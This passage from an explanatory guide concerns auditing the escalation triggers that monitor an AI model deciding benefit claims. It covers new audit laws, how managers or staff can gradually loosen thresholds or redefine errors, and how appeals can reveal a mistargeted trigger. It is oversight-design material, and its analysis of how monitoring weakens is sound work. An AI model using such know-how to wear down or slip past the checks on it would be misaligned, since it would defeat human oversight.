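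Few laws yet require an outsider to audit a system's triggers. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law does not cover a benefits agency that runs an ordinary claims model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they know what to measure the controls against. In the meantime, the companies could write specifications for their own triggers, such as how soon a training run must stop after an alert,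 and the auditors could test against those.

### Loosening a threshold under pressure

An auditor has to compare the current escalation threshold with the original one, not just with last month's, because small reductions add up. Suppose a manager lowers the threshold to shrink a growing queue. With caseworkers wrong on 6% of hard claims, a review costs 2.2 in total, including the expected errors. Lowering the single-claim threshold from 0.89 to 0.87 lets the model decide some claims at an expected cost of about 2.4 each, which is hardly worse. But if the manager lowers it by another 0.02 in each of the next four busy months, it falls to 0.79. The claims that are no longer reviewed after the last reduction then have an expected cost of about 4 each, nearly twice that of a caseworker's decision.

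The system-wide trigger is open to the same pressure, and raising its threshold also looks harmless on its own. Going from 5.25 to 7 would cut false alarms to roughly one every six years, which managers would welcome. If the model's error rate had doubled, the audit would already have grown to 400 checks a day, so detection would take only about half a day longer and about 20 more wrong decisions would get through.

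Staff can also weaken a trigger without changing its numerical threshold. They might record doubtful refusals as "matters of judgement" instead of errors, or leave difficult files open until after the daily count. The reporting table therefore treats changes to the sample and to the definition of an error as threshold changes. Planted errors help here too, because their correct answers are fixed in advance.

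The threshold should be open to change, since the original may have been wrong. The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification", which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, is a useful model. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's purpose. The agency could likewise approve a range beforehand, such as 0.87 to 0.93, and require a new review of the safety case for any threshold outside it. An emergency change could expire after two weeks unless the chief risk officer renews it.

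Refusing to let the manager change the threshold does not reduce the queue, so the specification should offer another way to relieve it, such as interim payments that start automatically when the backlog reaches a set size.

### Whether it was the right trigger

A trigger can pass all of these tests and still be the wrong trigger. For example, if the model's error rate rises to 10% on self-employed people's claims alone, the model gets 14 of those claims wrong every day, but the overall error rate barely changes and the score usually stays low. The replays with a doubled error rate and the drills still succeed, the logs are complete, and the auditor can truthfully report that the trigger works as written.

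Jarmak draws a similar distinction for automated software checks, between whether a check ran properly on the right version and whether it can distinguish good work from bad. Financial auditors also ask whether a company's control would prevent the problem if it worked, and then whether it did work. An audit of a trigger should give an opinion on each question, and each needs different evidence.

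The best evidence for auditing a trigger is harm that has already happened. The auditor could take the last 100 successful appeals against the model's decisions and work out which trigger should have caught each mistake, and when. In this example, about 30 of the appeals would come from self-employed people, who file only 8% of the claims the model decides, assuming they are as likely as others to be refused and to appeal. This strongly suggests that the agency needs a separate trigger for them. The auditor can then replay past decisions to measure how much sooner the new trigger would have fired and how many false alarms it would have added.

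Appeals reveal little about wrongly granted claims, so the auditor should trace a sample of overpayments in the same way. The auditor should also ask caseworkers which mistakes they keep correcting, because they may have noticed a pattern that no chart covers. These checks still miss failures that have never happened, and the auditor can only judge whether the agency has looked hard enough for them. Some auditors will decline to judge this, and their reports should state that they tested only whether the trigger works as written. Otherwise, readers may take a pass as evidence that the model is safe.
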